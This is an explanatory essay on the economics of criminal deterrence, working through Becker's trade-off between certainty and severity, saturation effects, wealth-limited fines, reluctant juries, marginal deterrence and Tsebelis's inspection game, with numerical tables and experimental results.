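Suppose that g is 50, q is 0.2, the speed constant is 0.01 a month and 10% of people steal at the start. With a severity of 200, each theft gains 10 on average, and the share of thieves grows to about 27% after a year, 55% after two years and 80% after three. With a severity of 300, each theft loses 10 on average, and the share falls to about 3% after a year and 1% after two. With a severity of exactly 250, the share stays at 10%.

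In the table, offending fell gradually as severity rose. Here everyone has the same gain from theft, so the long-run result switches from everyone stealing to nobody stealing at a severity of 250. Raising severity further only makes theft die out faster.

Copying is easier than calculating because nobody has to know q, but people do have to see the failures as well as the successes. If the thieves who were caught are in prison while the others have good bicycles, a newcomer sees the gain and not the penalty. The equation also assumes that q is fixed, so that the police catch one thief in five whether there are ten thieves or ten thousand. The result can be very different if the police respond to crime.

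### Higher fines and fewer police

In the offending condition, certainty and severity matter only through their product. A one in five chance of a fine of 250 has an expected penalty of 50, and so does a one in five hundred chance of a fine of 25,000. Either would leave half of the population in the table offending. But catching one offender in five takes far more police than catching one in five hundred, and American governments spent more than $3 billion on police and courts in 1965. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the state should lower certainty towards zero and raise severity to match.

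He aimed to minimise a total loss made up of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Fines keep the cost of punishment low because they move money from the offender to everyone else, so society loses little beyond the cost of collection. Prison harms the prisoner and also requires spending on guards and buildings. In theory, then, a high fine can replace a lot of policing at almost no cost.

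Becker thought the same temptation might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture. Taxpayers could see what policemen cost, and employing fewer of them had no obvious drawback. Beccaria would have disagreed with this policy, because he thought a small but certain punishment made a stronger impression than a severe one that people hoped to escape. The simple condition doesn't account for that difference.

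There are also practical obstacles, several of which Becker raised himself. Offenders may be unable to pay. He cited one study in which about half the people convicted of minor offences could not pay their fines, so a fine of 25,000 for stealing a bicycle would often become a prison sentence, and much of the saving would disappear. Juries may refuse to convict if the penalty is very high. Society may also count it as a loss when one thief is ruined and 499 others who did the same thing go free.

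The biggest complication is how offenders feel about risk. A one in two chance of losing 100 and a one in twenty chance of losing 1,000 both carry an expected penalty of 50, so someone who cares only about averages would respond to them in the same way. A cautious person with savings of 1,000 might value money by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. If an offence gains him 60, he will commit it under the first penalty but not under the second, which could wipe out his savings. A reckless person with the same savings might value money by its square, so that each extra unit matters more. If the offence gains him only 40, he will hold back under the first penalty and offend under the second.

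Making punishment harsher but less likely therefore works even better on cautious people, since it deters more of them and also saves money on police. It deters fewer reckless people. Durlauf and Nagin trace Becker's case for long, unlikely sentences to this kind of caution, though they think the evidence favours spending more on police and less on prison.

Becker thought that real offenders were, on balance, reckless in this sense. People with experience of the courts said that certainty mattered more than severity, and early studies of seven American felonies supported this. In his model, that is possible only if offenders like risk, and the best policy then usually involves a fair amount of both certainty and severity. But the inference depends on the rest of the model being right. A thief who hardly thinks about the later years of a sentence would also respond more to certainty, even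 without liking risk.

Becker also disputed Bentham's rule that punishment should be more severe where it is less certain. The rule makes sense if the legislator can't change how certain punishment is, but a legislator who can set both certainty and severity should often make both higher for the worst crimes. Becker found that pattern in American figures for 1960. Courts convicted someone for roughly 58% of known murders and 14% of known car thefts, and murderers served about ten years on average in state prisons, while car thieves served less than two.

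### Knowledge and conscience

Becker denied that his approach assumed "perfect knowledge" or lightning-fast calculation. It does assume that people have some belief about the penalty, and q and s in the condition are the values the offender believes. If a thief thinks his chance of punishment is 0.02 when it is 0.2, he treats a penalty of 250 as an expected loss of 5 instead of 50. Bentham warned that people can't keep an intricate code in mind, and advised leaving out refinements that did more harm by confusing people than they did good. Wang and Pei add that people misjudge risks even when the true probability is known.

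Bentham answered the objection that "passion does not calculate" by saying that everybody calculates, some less exactly than others, and he would not exclude even madmen. This is odd, because he had listed the insane among the people whom threats can't deter. His better reply was that greed is the most calculating of the passions, which makes calculation a more suitable model for theft than for a pub fight.

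The assumption of self-interest is harder to accept. Without a penalty, everyone in the table's population would steal. Most real people wouldn't, because they would feel guilty or care about the owner. Becker's model can include these motives, since he counted "psychic" income as part of the gain and allowed people to differ in their willingness to break the law. If guilt reduces everyone's gain by 30, a severity of 100 leaves 50% offending instead of 80%, and a severity of 350 is enough to stop everyone.

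Bentham knew that forces other than the law restrain people, but he told legislators not to count on them because nobody could measure them. A legislator who takes that advice will set harsher penalties than people with a conscience need. The adjustment for guilt also assumes that guilt stays the same when the penalty changes. Becker called a fine the price of an offence, but someone who thinks of it that way may no longer feel guilty about the offence.

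## Why can harsher penalties stop changing what offenders do?

In the population whose gains ran evenly from 0 to 100, everyone was deterred once severity reached the saturation point of 500. Raising severity to 1,000 doubles the expected penalty, but offending can't fall below zero. This is a good way for added severity to stop having an effect, because nobody offends and, if courts make no mistakes, nobody is punished.

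Harsher penalties can stop changing what offenders do because some people ignore penalties, can't pay them, or don't know about them. Courts may also hesitate to impose very harsh ones. The effect of extra severity sometimes only shrinks rather than stops. It can also reverse, so that a harsher penalty leads to more crime or to worse crimes.

### People who never respond

Suppose that one person in ten offends whatever the penalty, and that the other nine respond as before.

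| Severity (s) | Expected penalty (qs) | Share who offend | Average penalty per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| 250 | 50 | 55% | 27.5 |
| 400 | 80 | 28% | 22.4 |
| 500 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Raising the penalty from 400 to 500 prevents a lot of crime and cuts the total amount of punishment by more than half, but raising it again to 1,000 doubles the punishment and deters nobody else. At 500, everyone the penalty could influence has already stopped, though a legislator who looked only at the 10% still offending might think it was too mild. Longer sentences might still prevent crimes by keeping these people locked up, but this is incapacitation rather than deterrence.

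*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) describes a trade-off in lengthening prison sentences. A longer sentence deters some people, which saves the cost of imprisoning them, but everyone it fails to deter serves longer. Above the saturation point, lengthening the sentence deters no one else and only adds to the time offenders serve.

The effect stops abruptly at 500 because nobody in the example gains more than 100. Suppose instead that half the population gains more than 50, a quarter more than 100, an eighth more than 150, and so on. With the same certainty, every extra 250 of severity halves the number of offenders, so each increase deters fewer people than the last but still deters some. Raising severity from 250 to 500 deters another 25% of the population, while raising it from 750 to 1,000 deters about 6%.

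Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, used a model that combines the two patterns. More punishment always deters somebody, but crime never falls below a fixed level, so the effect of each increase must eventually become tiny. Taking into account the harm from crime and false convictions and the cost of careful trials, Rasmusen found that the best penalty sometimes jumps as an offence becomes more harmful, even though deterrence changes smoothly.

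### A faster decline, up to a point

Harsher penalties also stop changing the eventual outcome when people copy each other. In the copying model, theft died out whenever severity was above g/q, the gain from theft divided by the certainty of punishment, and raising severity further only ended it sooner. With a gain of 10 and a certainty of 0.2, that threshold is 50.

In the simple version of the equation, the decline could become as fast as anyone liked. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, start from a more explicit account of copying, which sets a maximum speed. A citizen compares his latest result with that of another citizen picked at random. If the other did better, he copies him with a probability equal to the difference between their results divided by Δ, the largest difference possible in the game. Dividing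 by Δ keeps the probability from exceeding one. Their model also lets the police change their behaviour, but if certainty stays fixed at q, the rate at which theft spreads is

(g − qs)/Δ

multiplied, as before, by x(1 − x), where x is the share of thieves. In this example Δ is s − g, the gap between an honest citizen and a thief who has just received the penalty (provided that nothing at stake for the police is larger). The last column below gives the time it takes for thieves to fall from 10% of the population to 1%. In one round, each citizen has on average one chance to copy somebody.

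| Severity (s) | Rate | Rounds to fall from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.04 | 60 |
| 110 | −0.12 | 20 |
| 1,010 | −0.192 | 12.5 |
| without limit | −0.2 | 12 |

Raising severity from 60 to 110 saves 40 rounds, but raising it from 110 to 1,010 saves fewer than eight. This is because a thief who has just received the penalty and compares himself with an honest neighbour is already certain to give up stealing, so a harsher penalty can't make him more likely to stop. Only a fifth of thieves are in that position at any time.

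In this model, harsher penalties still make honest people less likely to copy a thief who got away, because a gain of 10 is small next to a penalty of 1,010. That effect depends on how Ishikawa and Fontanari scaled the probabilities, and real people may find the thief's gain just as tempting as before. But some ceiling would remain under other scalings, since a probability can't exceed one. In this version the ceiling is q, so doubling the certainty of punishment would double the maximum speed.

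### Years that are far away

The tenth year of a prison sentence is a long way off when someone is deciding whether to commit a robbery. Suppose that he discounts the future at a rate r of 0.2 a year, so that a day in prison a year from now counts about 82% as much as a day in prison today. If prison would start at once, a sentence of T years weighs as much with him as

(1 − e^(−rT))/r

years would without discounting. Five years count as 3.16, ten as 4.32 and twenty as 4.91. The second decade adds only about seven months. No sentence, however long, can count as more than five years.

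The chance of escaping punishment reduces this further. If courts punish one robbery in five, even an endless sentence has an expected penalty of one year. At that rate, no prison term would deter him from a robbery worth more to him than that. But if courts punished two robberies in five, a ten-year sentence would have an expected penalty of 1.73 years.

The ceiling depends on how people discount. The weight in Wang and Pei's drink-driving model, 1/(1 + kt), falls more slowly in the long run. When Wang and Pei add up these weights over a prison term that begins immediately, the total is

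ln(1 + kT)/k

and this has no upper limit. With k at 0.2, sentences of five, ten and twenty years count as 3.47, 5.49 and 8.05 years. Longer sentences always add something, but for very impatient people they add very little. If k is 1, a sentence has to last about 19 years to count as three, and about 54 years to count as four. The formula may have no ceiling, but a human life does.

Discounting limits the effect of longer sentences but not of worse conditions. In Wang and Pei's formula, making prison twice as unpleasant doubles the weight of the whole sentence, including its first day. They point out that this would cost the state little, and that someone who ignored the prisoner's well-being would recommend an infinitely unpleasant punishment. They avoid that conclusion by counting the offender's suffering as a social cost.

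### Fines that people cannot pay

A fine can't take more than a person has. The bicycle thief who gained 100 and faced a one in fifty chance of punishment would stop only if the fine were above 5,000. If he owns only 1,000, the court will collect 1,000 whether it sets the fine at 5,000 or 50,000, so his expected fine is 20 in both cases. A fine could deter him only if the courts punished more than one theft in ten.

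In Polinsky and Shavell's model, an offender's wealth limits how much a fine can deter him. They want people to pay for the harm they cause, so that someone commits a harmful act only if he gains more from it than others lose. If his wealth is less than the harm, the most a fine can do is take everything he has, and too many people will still offend. For simplicity, they assume that he can't use the gain itself to pay. That fits their example of someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness, if he has eaten it, but not a thief who still has the bicycle he stole, because the state can take that too.

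The limit also weakens Becker's case for high fines and few police when some people are much richer than others. Suppose half the population owns 1,000 each and the other half owns 10,000 each. A fine of 10,000 with a 1% chance of punishment costs rich offenders 100 on average, but poor offenders only 10, because they can pay no more than 1,000. A fine of 1,000 with a 10% chance costs both groups 100 on average. This second policy requires more police, but the first hardly deters the poorer half. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) concluded more generally that the best fine is usually below the wealth of the richest people, and may well be below the wealth of most people.

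Courts can still imprison an offender who can't pay any more in fines, but prison has a maximum too. Polinsky and Shavell assume that this maximum is life imprisonment and that it is the same for everyone. In practice, a life sentence takes many more years from a man of 25 than from a man of 75. The threat of a longer sentence can't deter someone already serving life, because he has no more years for a court to take.

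### Penalties that people do not know or do not understand

Suppose a legislature raises severity from 250 to 400 in the original population, but only one person in ten hears about it. Offending then falls from 50% to 47%, rather than to the 20% it would reach if everyone had heard. Raising the penalty further would not affect the other nine, but telling them about the existing penalty would.

Even people who have been punished may not know what they did to cause it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, tested 135 psychology students with a computer game called Planets and Pirates. The students could click on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, clicking on one planet also had a 20% chance of summoning a pirate ship, which took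 a fifth of the player's points. The other planet summoned only a harmless ship. Nine minutes later, 43 students had learned to avoid the dangerous planet and 92 had not.

The 92 disliked the attacks as much as the other students did and liked the rewards slightly less, so caring less about losing points or more about earning them doesn't explain their behavior. They knew which ship was dangerous but hadn't learned which planet summoned it. Some ships gave players a chance to buy a shield, and these students used it about as often as the others, but they didn't save it for the pirates. Questionnaires about impulsivity, anxiety and personality didn't distinguish the two groups. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, an earlier study of rats, similarly found that differences in fear or in the pursuit of reward didn't explain why some rats kept doing what brought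 punishment.

If that explanation is right, a harsher attack would have made these students more miserable without showing them what to stop doing. Information should help more, and it did in later experiments. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how 167 people played the game and were then told which planet was attracting the pirates. Of these, 34 had already worked it out for themselves, and another 92 changed their behaviour once they knew. The remaining 41 largely carried on as before, although everyone had to pass a test on the explanation before continuing.

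In one experiment, some players had a 40% chance of summoning a ship that would take 10% of their points, while others had a 10% chance of summoning one that would take 40%. The average loss per click, qs, was 4% in both cases, so the offending condition predicts the same behaviour. But players facing frequent, mild attacks avoided the dangerous planet more than those facing rare, severe ones.

In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) found the same thing with 267 people from 24 countries. Seventy players learned from experience, 126 changed only after the explanation, and 71 mostly persisted even then. The persistent players could report fairly accurately what they had been doing and said it was the best way to gain points, so they weren't clicking out of habit. When the researchers retested 128 of the players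 six months later, most fell into the same category as before.

It isn't certain that rarity mattered only because it made the game harder to learn. The researchers report that the difference between frequent and rare attacks disappeared once they controlled for each player's category. But they defined the categories by how much people avoided the dangerous planet, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Some players may have liked risk, as Becker suggested real offenders do.

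The game also models some offences better than others. A man imprisoned for stealing a bicycle knows what he is being punished for. But someone who receives an unexpected tax penalty may not know which entry on the form was wrong, and doubling the penalty won't help him find out.

### Courts that hesitate

A harsher penalty can also make punishment less certain. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, objected to models that let the state choose certainty and severity separately. He argued that if courts can convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Giving every offence the maximum penalty might then encourage crime.

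A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a juror thinks that freeing a guilty person is as bad as B, and that convicting an innocent one is as bad as C. If the defendant is guilty with probability P, the juror should convict when PB is greater than (1 − P)C, or in other words when

P > C/(B + C)

A harsher penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse, so C rises and the juror demands stronger evidence. If B is 100 and C equals the severity, the juror convicts at a severity of 100 when guilt is more than 50% likely, but at a severity of 900 only when it is more than 90% likely.

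Suppose also that, across trials of guilty people, the evidence leaves P equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The expected penalty for a guilty defendant is then 50 at a severity of 100, 75 at 300 and 90 at 900, and it never reaches 100. Raising severity has less and less effect, but it doesn't lower the expected penalty. The expected penalty falls only if a 1% increase in severity reduces certainty by more than 1%. That happens if jurors think doubling the penalty makes a wrongful conviction four times as bad. If C is still 100 at a severity of 100, the expected penalty is still 50 at that severity, but it falls to 40 at 200 and to about 24 at 400.

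In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied the verdicts of real juries at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times, so they could compare verdicts for offences that had just stopped being capital with verdicts for other offences. They also studied the effect of the American Revolution, which suddenly stopped Britain from shipping convicts to America. Juries convicted more often after both changes, and the increases lasted. According to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), the chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points when the death penalty ended and by about 5 points when transportation stopped.

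This is good evidence that severity reduces certainty, but not that harsher penalties had been encouraging crime. Suppose that juries convicted half of the defendants on a capital charge, and that abolishing the death penalty raised this to 72%. Conviction would have become 44% more likely, but the expected penalty would still have fallen unless death was less than 1.44 times as bad as the penalty that replaced it. Few defendants would have thought so. The reluctance of juries to convict probably weakened the death penalty's deterrent effect without eliminating it.

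Like jurors, police, prosecutors and judges can hesitate to enforce a harsh penalty. Hjalmarsson told the American Economic Association that making drug trafficking a capital offence, an idea then associated with President Trump, might fail completely as a deterrent if these groups thought the penalty disproportionate. Andreoni concluded that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence. He based this on what deters people, so a free will sceptic could accept that the penalty should "fit the crime" without believing that anybody deserves it.

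Harsher penalties may lead judges to convict less often, even if the judges don't object to them. In *Modelling crime response to deterrence* (Nurhan and Short, 2026), a judge estimates how likely a defendant is to be guilty from both the evidence and how common crime is. The same evidence is less convincing where crime is rare, just as a cough is less likely to mean tuberculosis where hardly anyone has the disease. So if the judge demands strong proof, a harsher penalty that reduces crime also makes the judge less likely to convict, which undoes some of the penalty's effect. Crime can never reach zero in this model, because the judge would then convict nobody and everyone with something to gain would offend.

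The judge could avoid this problem by accepting weaker proof. Nurhan and Short show that if the judge always chooses the standard of proof that minimises crime, harsher penalties keep reducing crime without limit. But the court then punishes more innocent people. In one simulation, lowering the standard from a 56% probability of guilt to 19% reduces the crime rate only from 20% to 19%, while raising the share of innocent people whom the court punishes from 2% to 18%.

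Nurhan and Short therefore regard minimising crime alone as a poor goal, and say the judge and legislator should minimise the total of crime and harm to innocent people. This doesn't always rule out extreme penalties. If the harm to an innocent person is proportional to severity, the total keeps falling as penalties become harsher and convictions rarer, so there is no best severity. A moderate penalty is best only if the harm rises much faster than severity. In the simulation, it rises with the sixth power of severity, which Nurhan and Short chose so that a best penalty would exist.

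### The same penalty for a worse crime

The penalty for a lesser crime can also be so harsh that the law has no heavier one left for a worse crime. The economist George Stigler thought this was the main reason not to make every penalty as severe as possible. He gives two examples in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has already committed an assault has no further penalty to fear for killing. If a thief will lose his hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000.

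Stigler called the missing effect marginal deterrence, which depends on the difference between two expected penalties. Someone choosing between a small theft and a large one will prefer the large one if the extra gain exceeds the extra expected penalty. When both thefts carry the same certainty and severity of punishment, the extra expected penalty is zero. Stigler added that the number of offences also matters. If each theft carries a 10% chance of conviction, someone who steals ten times has a 65% chance of at least one conviction, so one big theft may be safer than many small ones.

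He also wrote that the marginal deterrence of heavy punishments could be "very small or even negative". It could be negative if, for example, burglary and murder carry the same penalty. Suppose a witness has seen a burglar, who now has a 50% chance of being punished, and killing the witness would reduce that chance to 30%. Killing the witness would then lower the burglar's expected penalty by 20 if the penalty is 100, and by 200 if it is 1,000. If his reluctance to kill is equivalent to a penalty of 50, he will spare the witness when the penalty is 100 and kill the witness when it is 1,000.

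If we ignore the burglar's reluctance to kill, the penalty for murder would have to be more than five-thirds of the penalty for burglary to remove the temptation to kill the witness. That is impossible if burglary already carries the maximum penalty, though the legislature could reduce the penalty for burglary. A higher chance of punishment can also remove the temptation. Stigler expected the state to pursue people more tenaciously for larger crimes. If killing the witness raised the burglar's chance of punishment to 60%, he would have a reason not to do it even if both crimes carried the same penalty.

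The harsher penalty can still deter burglary. People deciding whether to become burglars have more to fear at a severity of 1,000 than at 100. So there may well be fewer burglaries, but more of them may end in murder.

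## Why can the crime rate stay the same when the police respond to it?

Most of the models so far treat the certainty of punishment as fixed. In practice, checking on people takes effort, and inspectors who never catch anybody have little reason to keep checking. If a harsher penalty scares thieves away, inspectors may check less often, which may bring the thieves back. The inspection game models this situation by having citizens choose whether to offend and inspectors choose whether to check, each responding to the other. In the simplest version, once the penalty exceeds the gain from stealing, making the penalty harsher does not change the crime rate.

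### The inspection game

Suppose a citizen gains g by stealing but suffers a penalty s if an inspector checks on him. An inspector spends k, in money or effort, on each check and earns a reward r if it catches a thief. Inspectors catch every thief they check, so the certainty of punishment, q, is the share of citizens they check.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen steals | citizen g − s, inspector r − k | citizen g, inspector 0 |
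| Citizen doesn't steal | citizen 0, inspector −k | citizen 0, inspector 0 |

Suppose the penalty for stealing exceeds the gain, and an inspector's reward for catching a thief exceeds the cost of a check. Then the situation can't be stable if all the potential thieves make the same choice and all the inspectors do too. If everybody stole, every inspector would check. Nobody would then steal, so the inspectors would stop checking because it was wasted effort, and everybody would steal again.

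The only resting point is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its choices at rates that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. Let x be the share of citizens who steal. A check earns xr − k on average, so inspectors don't mind whether they check when

x = k/r

A theft earns g − qs on average, so citizens don't mind whether they steal when

q = g/s

Severity affects how often inspectors check, but it doesn't appear in the formula for the crime rate. Suppose g is 10, k is 2 and r is 10.

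| Severity (s) | Share who steal | Share whom inspectors check | Share who receive the penalty | Average penalty per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 20 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| 50 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2 |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 2 |

At a severity of 5, everyone steals even though the inspectors check everybody, because the gain from theft exceeds the penalty. Once severity passes 10, the crime rate drops to 20% and stays there. The saturation point of this game is therefore g.

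Suppose severity rises from 20 to 100 while inspectors are still checking half the population. A theft now loses 40 on average, so people stop stealing. If crime falls to 5%, a check earns 0.5 on average but costs 2, so inspectors stop checking. Once they check fewer than 10% of people, stealing is profitable again, and crime rises until one citizen in five is a thief and checking is worth its cost.

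When certainty was fixed, a harsher threat could sometimes reduce the total amount of punishment. Here the total stays at 2 per head, and a harsher penalty only concentrates it on fewer people. The only benefit of a severity of 100 is that inspectors spend 0.2 per citizen on checks instead of 1. Someone who thinks nobody deserves to suffer should find that saving a rather weak reason for the harsher penalty.

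The result also holds when people have different gains. In the population whose gains ran evenly from 0 to 100, inspectors with these payoffs would also settle at a crime rate of 20%, which requires an expected penalty of 80. They would check 20% of people at a severity of 400 and 10% at 800. Below a severity of 80, they would check everybody, and raising the penalty would still reduce crime.

### Tsebelis's claim

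Severity does not affect the crime rate because that rate has to be whatever makes a check barely worthwhile. Halving the cost of a check to 1, or doubling the reward to 20, would cut crime to 10% without changing how often inspectors check. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, argued that this pattern holds under a wide variety of conditions. Anyone who wants less crime should therefore change the police's payoffs.

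Tsebelis had earlier called the usual way of thinking the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". A man alone on an island has only nature to deal with, and the weather doesn't change in response to what he does. Drivers who ask "what is the chance of being caught?" treat that chance as fixed in the same way, even though the police watch what drivers do and respond to it.

The mixed equilibrium doesn't require thieves to choose at random, so it could exist in a world where earlier causes had settled who would steal. In *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, Chiarini and Marzano (2016) point out that a citizen who expects inspectors to play their equilibrium strategy does equally well whatever he chooses, so he has no reason to play his own equilibrium strategy. They prefer an interpretation from the game theorist John Harsanyi, in which people know small things about their own payoffs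 that the other side doesn't. For example, a taxpayer may know how good his chances on appeal would be. Each person then has a definite best choice and only looks random from outside. As these private differences shrink, the rates approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

### When a harsher penalty changes the inspectors' payoffs

Chiarini and Marzano's main objection is that s and r are often connected. A tax authority collects the fines it imposes, so a bigger fine is also a bigger reward for an audit. Suppose someone owes a tax T, the fine for evasion is d times the tax, and an audit costs c. The evasion rate is then

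c/(T(1 + d))

and the audit rate is 1/(1 + d). If the tax is 100 and an audit costs 20, raising the fine from 100 to 300 halves evasion from 10% to 5%, even though audits fall from 50% to 25%. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, get a similar result when inspections sometimes miss the offender, provided that the inspector keeps the fine.

This is a good reply for fines, but a harsher punishment can also make a catch worth less to the officer. An officer gains nothing from a prisoner's extra years, and may hate sending people to a brutal prison. If a harsher sentence lowered the value of a catch from 10 to 5, crime would double to 40%. Juries at the Old Bailey were similarly reluctant when the penalty was death.

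In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested how enforcers respond to a harsher penalty. They put 675 people into online groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. An enforcer chose the chance of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, at a cost that rose from 75 to 750 points. The sanction was between 100 and 1,900 points. Enforcers chose more detection at higher sanctions, the reverse of what happens in the inspection game, but only when a player had chosen the sanction and not when a computer had drawn it at random.

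The enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone, so this doesn't test the inspection game directly. It does suggest that some people enforce rules because they care about them, and that they may take a deliberately harsh penalty as a reason to enforce more. There is little evidence about the highest sanctions, since only 27 of the 151 groups with a chosen sanction had one of 1,300 or more. The players who might take the money saw the sanction but not the chance of detection. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions and a third expected less, so on average they didn't expect the chance of detection to change with the sanction, but they still took less when the sanction was higher.

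In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the game using empirical studies and more detailed payoffs. In this version, severity may affect offending, though less reliably than crime prevention programmes that reward people for having no criminal record. In the simpler game, such rewards would fail for the same reason as penalties. Paying honest citizens 5 would halve the net gain from theft, and inspectors would respond by checking half as often. Pradiptyo's comparison also assumes that the authority keeps enforcement constant, whereas Tsebelis expected the authority to change it.

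### Inspectors who can commit

Nobody in the inspection game can promise to keep checking. If the state could make that promise, it could prevent every theft, and a harsher penalty would make this cheaper. At a severity of 100, checking 11% of people makes the expected penalty 11, which is more than any theft is worth, and costs 0.22 per citizen. At a severity of 20, the state would have to check 51% of people, at a cost of 1.02 per citizen.

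The state's promise to check is hard to keep, because the state loses 2 on every check when nobody steals. It is tempted to stop checking, just as it is tempted to let off a thief once the threat of prison has failed, and it needs similar remedies, such as a fixed inspection quota.

The effect of announcing an inspection rate also depends on the inspector's motives. Chiarini and Marzano mention a variant by Andreozzi in which the inspector moves first and citizens respond. Suppose the inspector cares only about money from catches, and severity is 100. His best policy is to announce a rate just below 10%, so that everybody steals and he makes about 0.8 per citizen. Deterring everyone would cost him 0.2 per citizen. He would choose deterrence only if each theft harmed him by more than 1. Doubling the reward for a catch raises that threshold to 2, so paying inspectors more, as Tsebelis advises,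 could increase crime in this variant.

An authority may not know how hard its inspectors are working. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its inspector detects. In the population with gains from 0 to 100 and a severity of 100, if the inspector checks 20% of people, 80% of them steal and the inspector catches 16% of the population. If the inspector checks 80%, only 20% steal, and the inspector again catches 16%. The authority sees the same result in both cases, so an inspector who dislikes work will check only 20%. A harsher penalty lowers the highest rate of checking that the authority can bring about, which can reduce deterrence.

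### The game in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested Tsebelis's claim on 196 students in Leipzig. They earned money in a knowledge quiz and then became either citizens or inspectors for 30 rounds. Each round randomly grouped two citizens with two inspectors. A citizen could steal from the other citizen, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one citizen, and earned 10 for catching a thief. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

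With those payoffs, the theft rate should be 50% whatever the penalty. Inspectors should check 83% of the time when the penalty is 6 and 20% of the time when it is 25. Rauhut and Junker (2009) report what happened in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

| Penalty | Predicted thefts | Actual thefts | Predicted checks | Actual checks |
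|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was harsher, as Tsebelis would expect, but theft also fell. In slides for a 2006 conference, *Crime and punishment*, Rauhut estimated that the harsher penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and checks by 15.

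Inspectors checked less often when the penalty was harsh, but not by enough to cancel its effect. In the sessions that began with the mild penalty, they checked about 52% of the time under that penalty, so a thief faced an expected penalty of about 3, less than the gain of 5. Under the harsh penalty they checked about 36% of the time, and the expected penalty was about 9. It would have been 13 if they had kept checking at the old rate, so the drop in inspections removed roughly two-fifths of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

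The response may have been weak partly because inspectors had little at stake. According to the slides, a point was worth 10 cents to a citizen but only 2 cents to an inspector, so an unnecessary check cost an inspector 10 cents. Rauhut also found that people learned slowly in this game, and 15 rounds at each penalty may have been too few.

Rauhut and Junker offer a different explanation. They simulated players whose decisions combined calculation with chance. Without chance, average theft and inspection rates matched the mixed equilibrium. When decisions were about half chance, the rates resembled those of the real players. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they aren't fully rational, whereas most writers on deterrence assume that punishment works to the extent that people are rational. I'm not sure how far to trust this conclusion. They acknowledge that their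 results depend on the kind of randomness they chose, and we can't learn much about what the players were thinking from a model that is half chance.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) later tested the other half of Tsebelis's claim by giving 200 people a similar game and varying the inspectors' incentives instead of the penalty. Stronger incentives reduced crime, as predicted. They also increased inspections, although in equilibrium they shouldn't. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as the other side's.

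### Why crime may rise and fall instead of settling

The mixed equilibrium is a resting point, but nothing need pull people towards it. Suppose citizens and inspectors copy colleagues who are doing better, as in the replicator equation. Ishikawa and Fontanari derive a pair of equations for this:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − qs)/Δ

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(rx − k)/(αΔ)

α is the number of inspectors per citizen. A smaller α makes the inspection rate change faster, because in their model each member of a smaller group gets more chances to copy someone. Δ is the same scaling factor as before, the largest possible difference in payoffs.

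Theft grows when inspection is below g/s, and inspection grows when theft is above k/r. Each therefore chases the other in a loop. The quantity

q^(αg) · (1 − q)^(α(s − g)) · x^k · (1 − x)^(r − k)

never changes along the way, so the loop neither shrinks into the equilibrium nor spreads outwards.

Suppose there is one inspector for every ten citizens, and the population has settled at a severity of 20, where 20% of citizens steal and the inspection rate is 50%. The legislature then raises severity to 100, and theft falls to about 1.4%. Because there is so little theft to catch, inspection falls to about 0.1%, and theft then climbs to about 62% before enough inspectors return to bring it down. If a minister announced the results at the first low point, the policy would appear successful until theft rose again.

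The average crime rate over a complete loop is still k/r, or 20%, the same as in the equilibrium. Dividing the second equation by q(1 − q) turns its left side into the rate of change of ln(q/(1 − q)). Since q ends the loop where it started, the total change in ln(q/(1 − q)) is zero. The average of rx − k must therefore also be zero, which makes the average of x equal to k/r.

### Small populations

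Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that severity matters again when the population is finite. If theft falls to 1.4% in a town of 1,000, only 14 thieves are left, and all of them might stop by chance. Theft could then never return, because people in this model only copy each other. Similarly, if every inspector happened to be checking, no inspector would be left staying at home for the others to copy.

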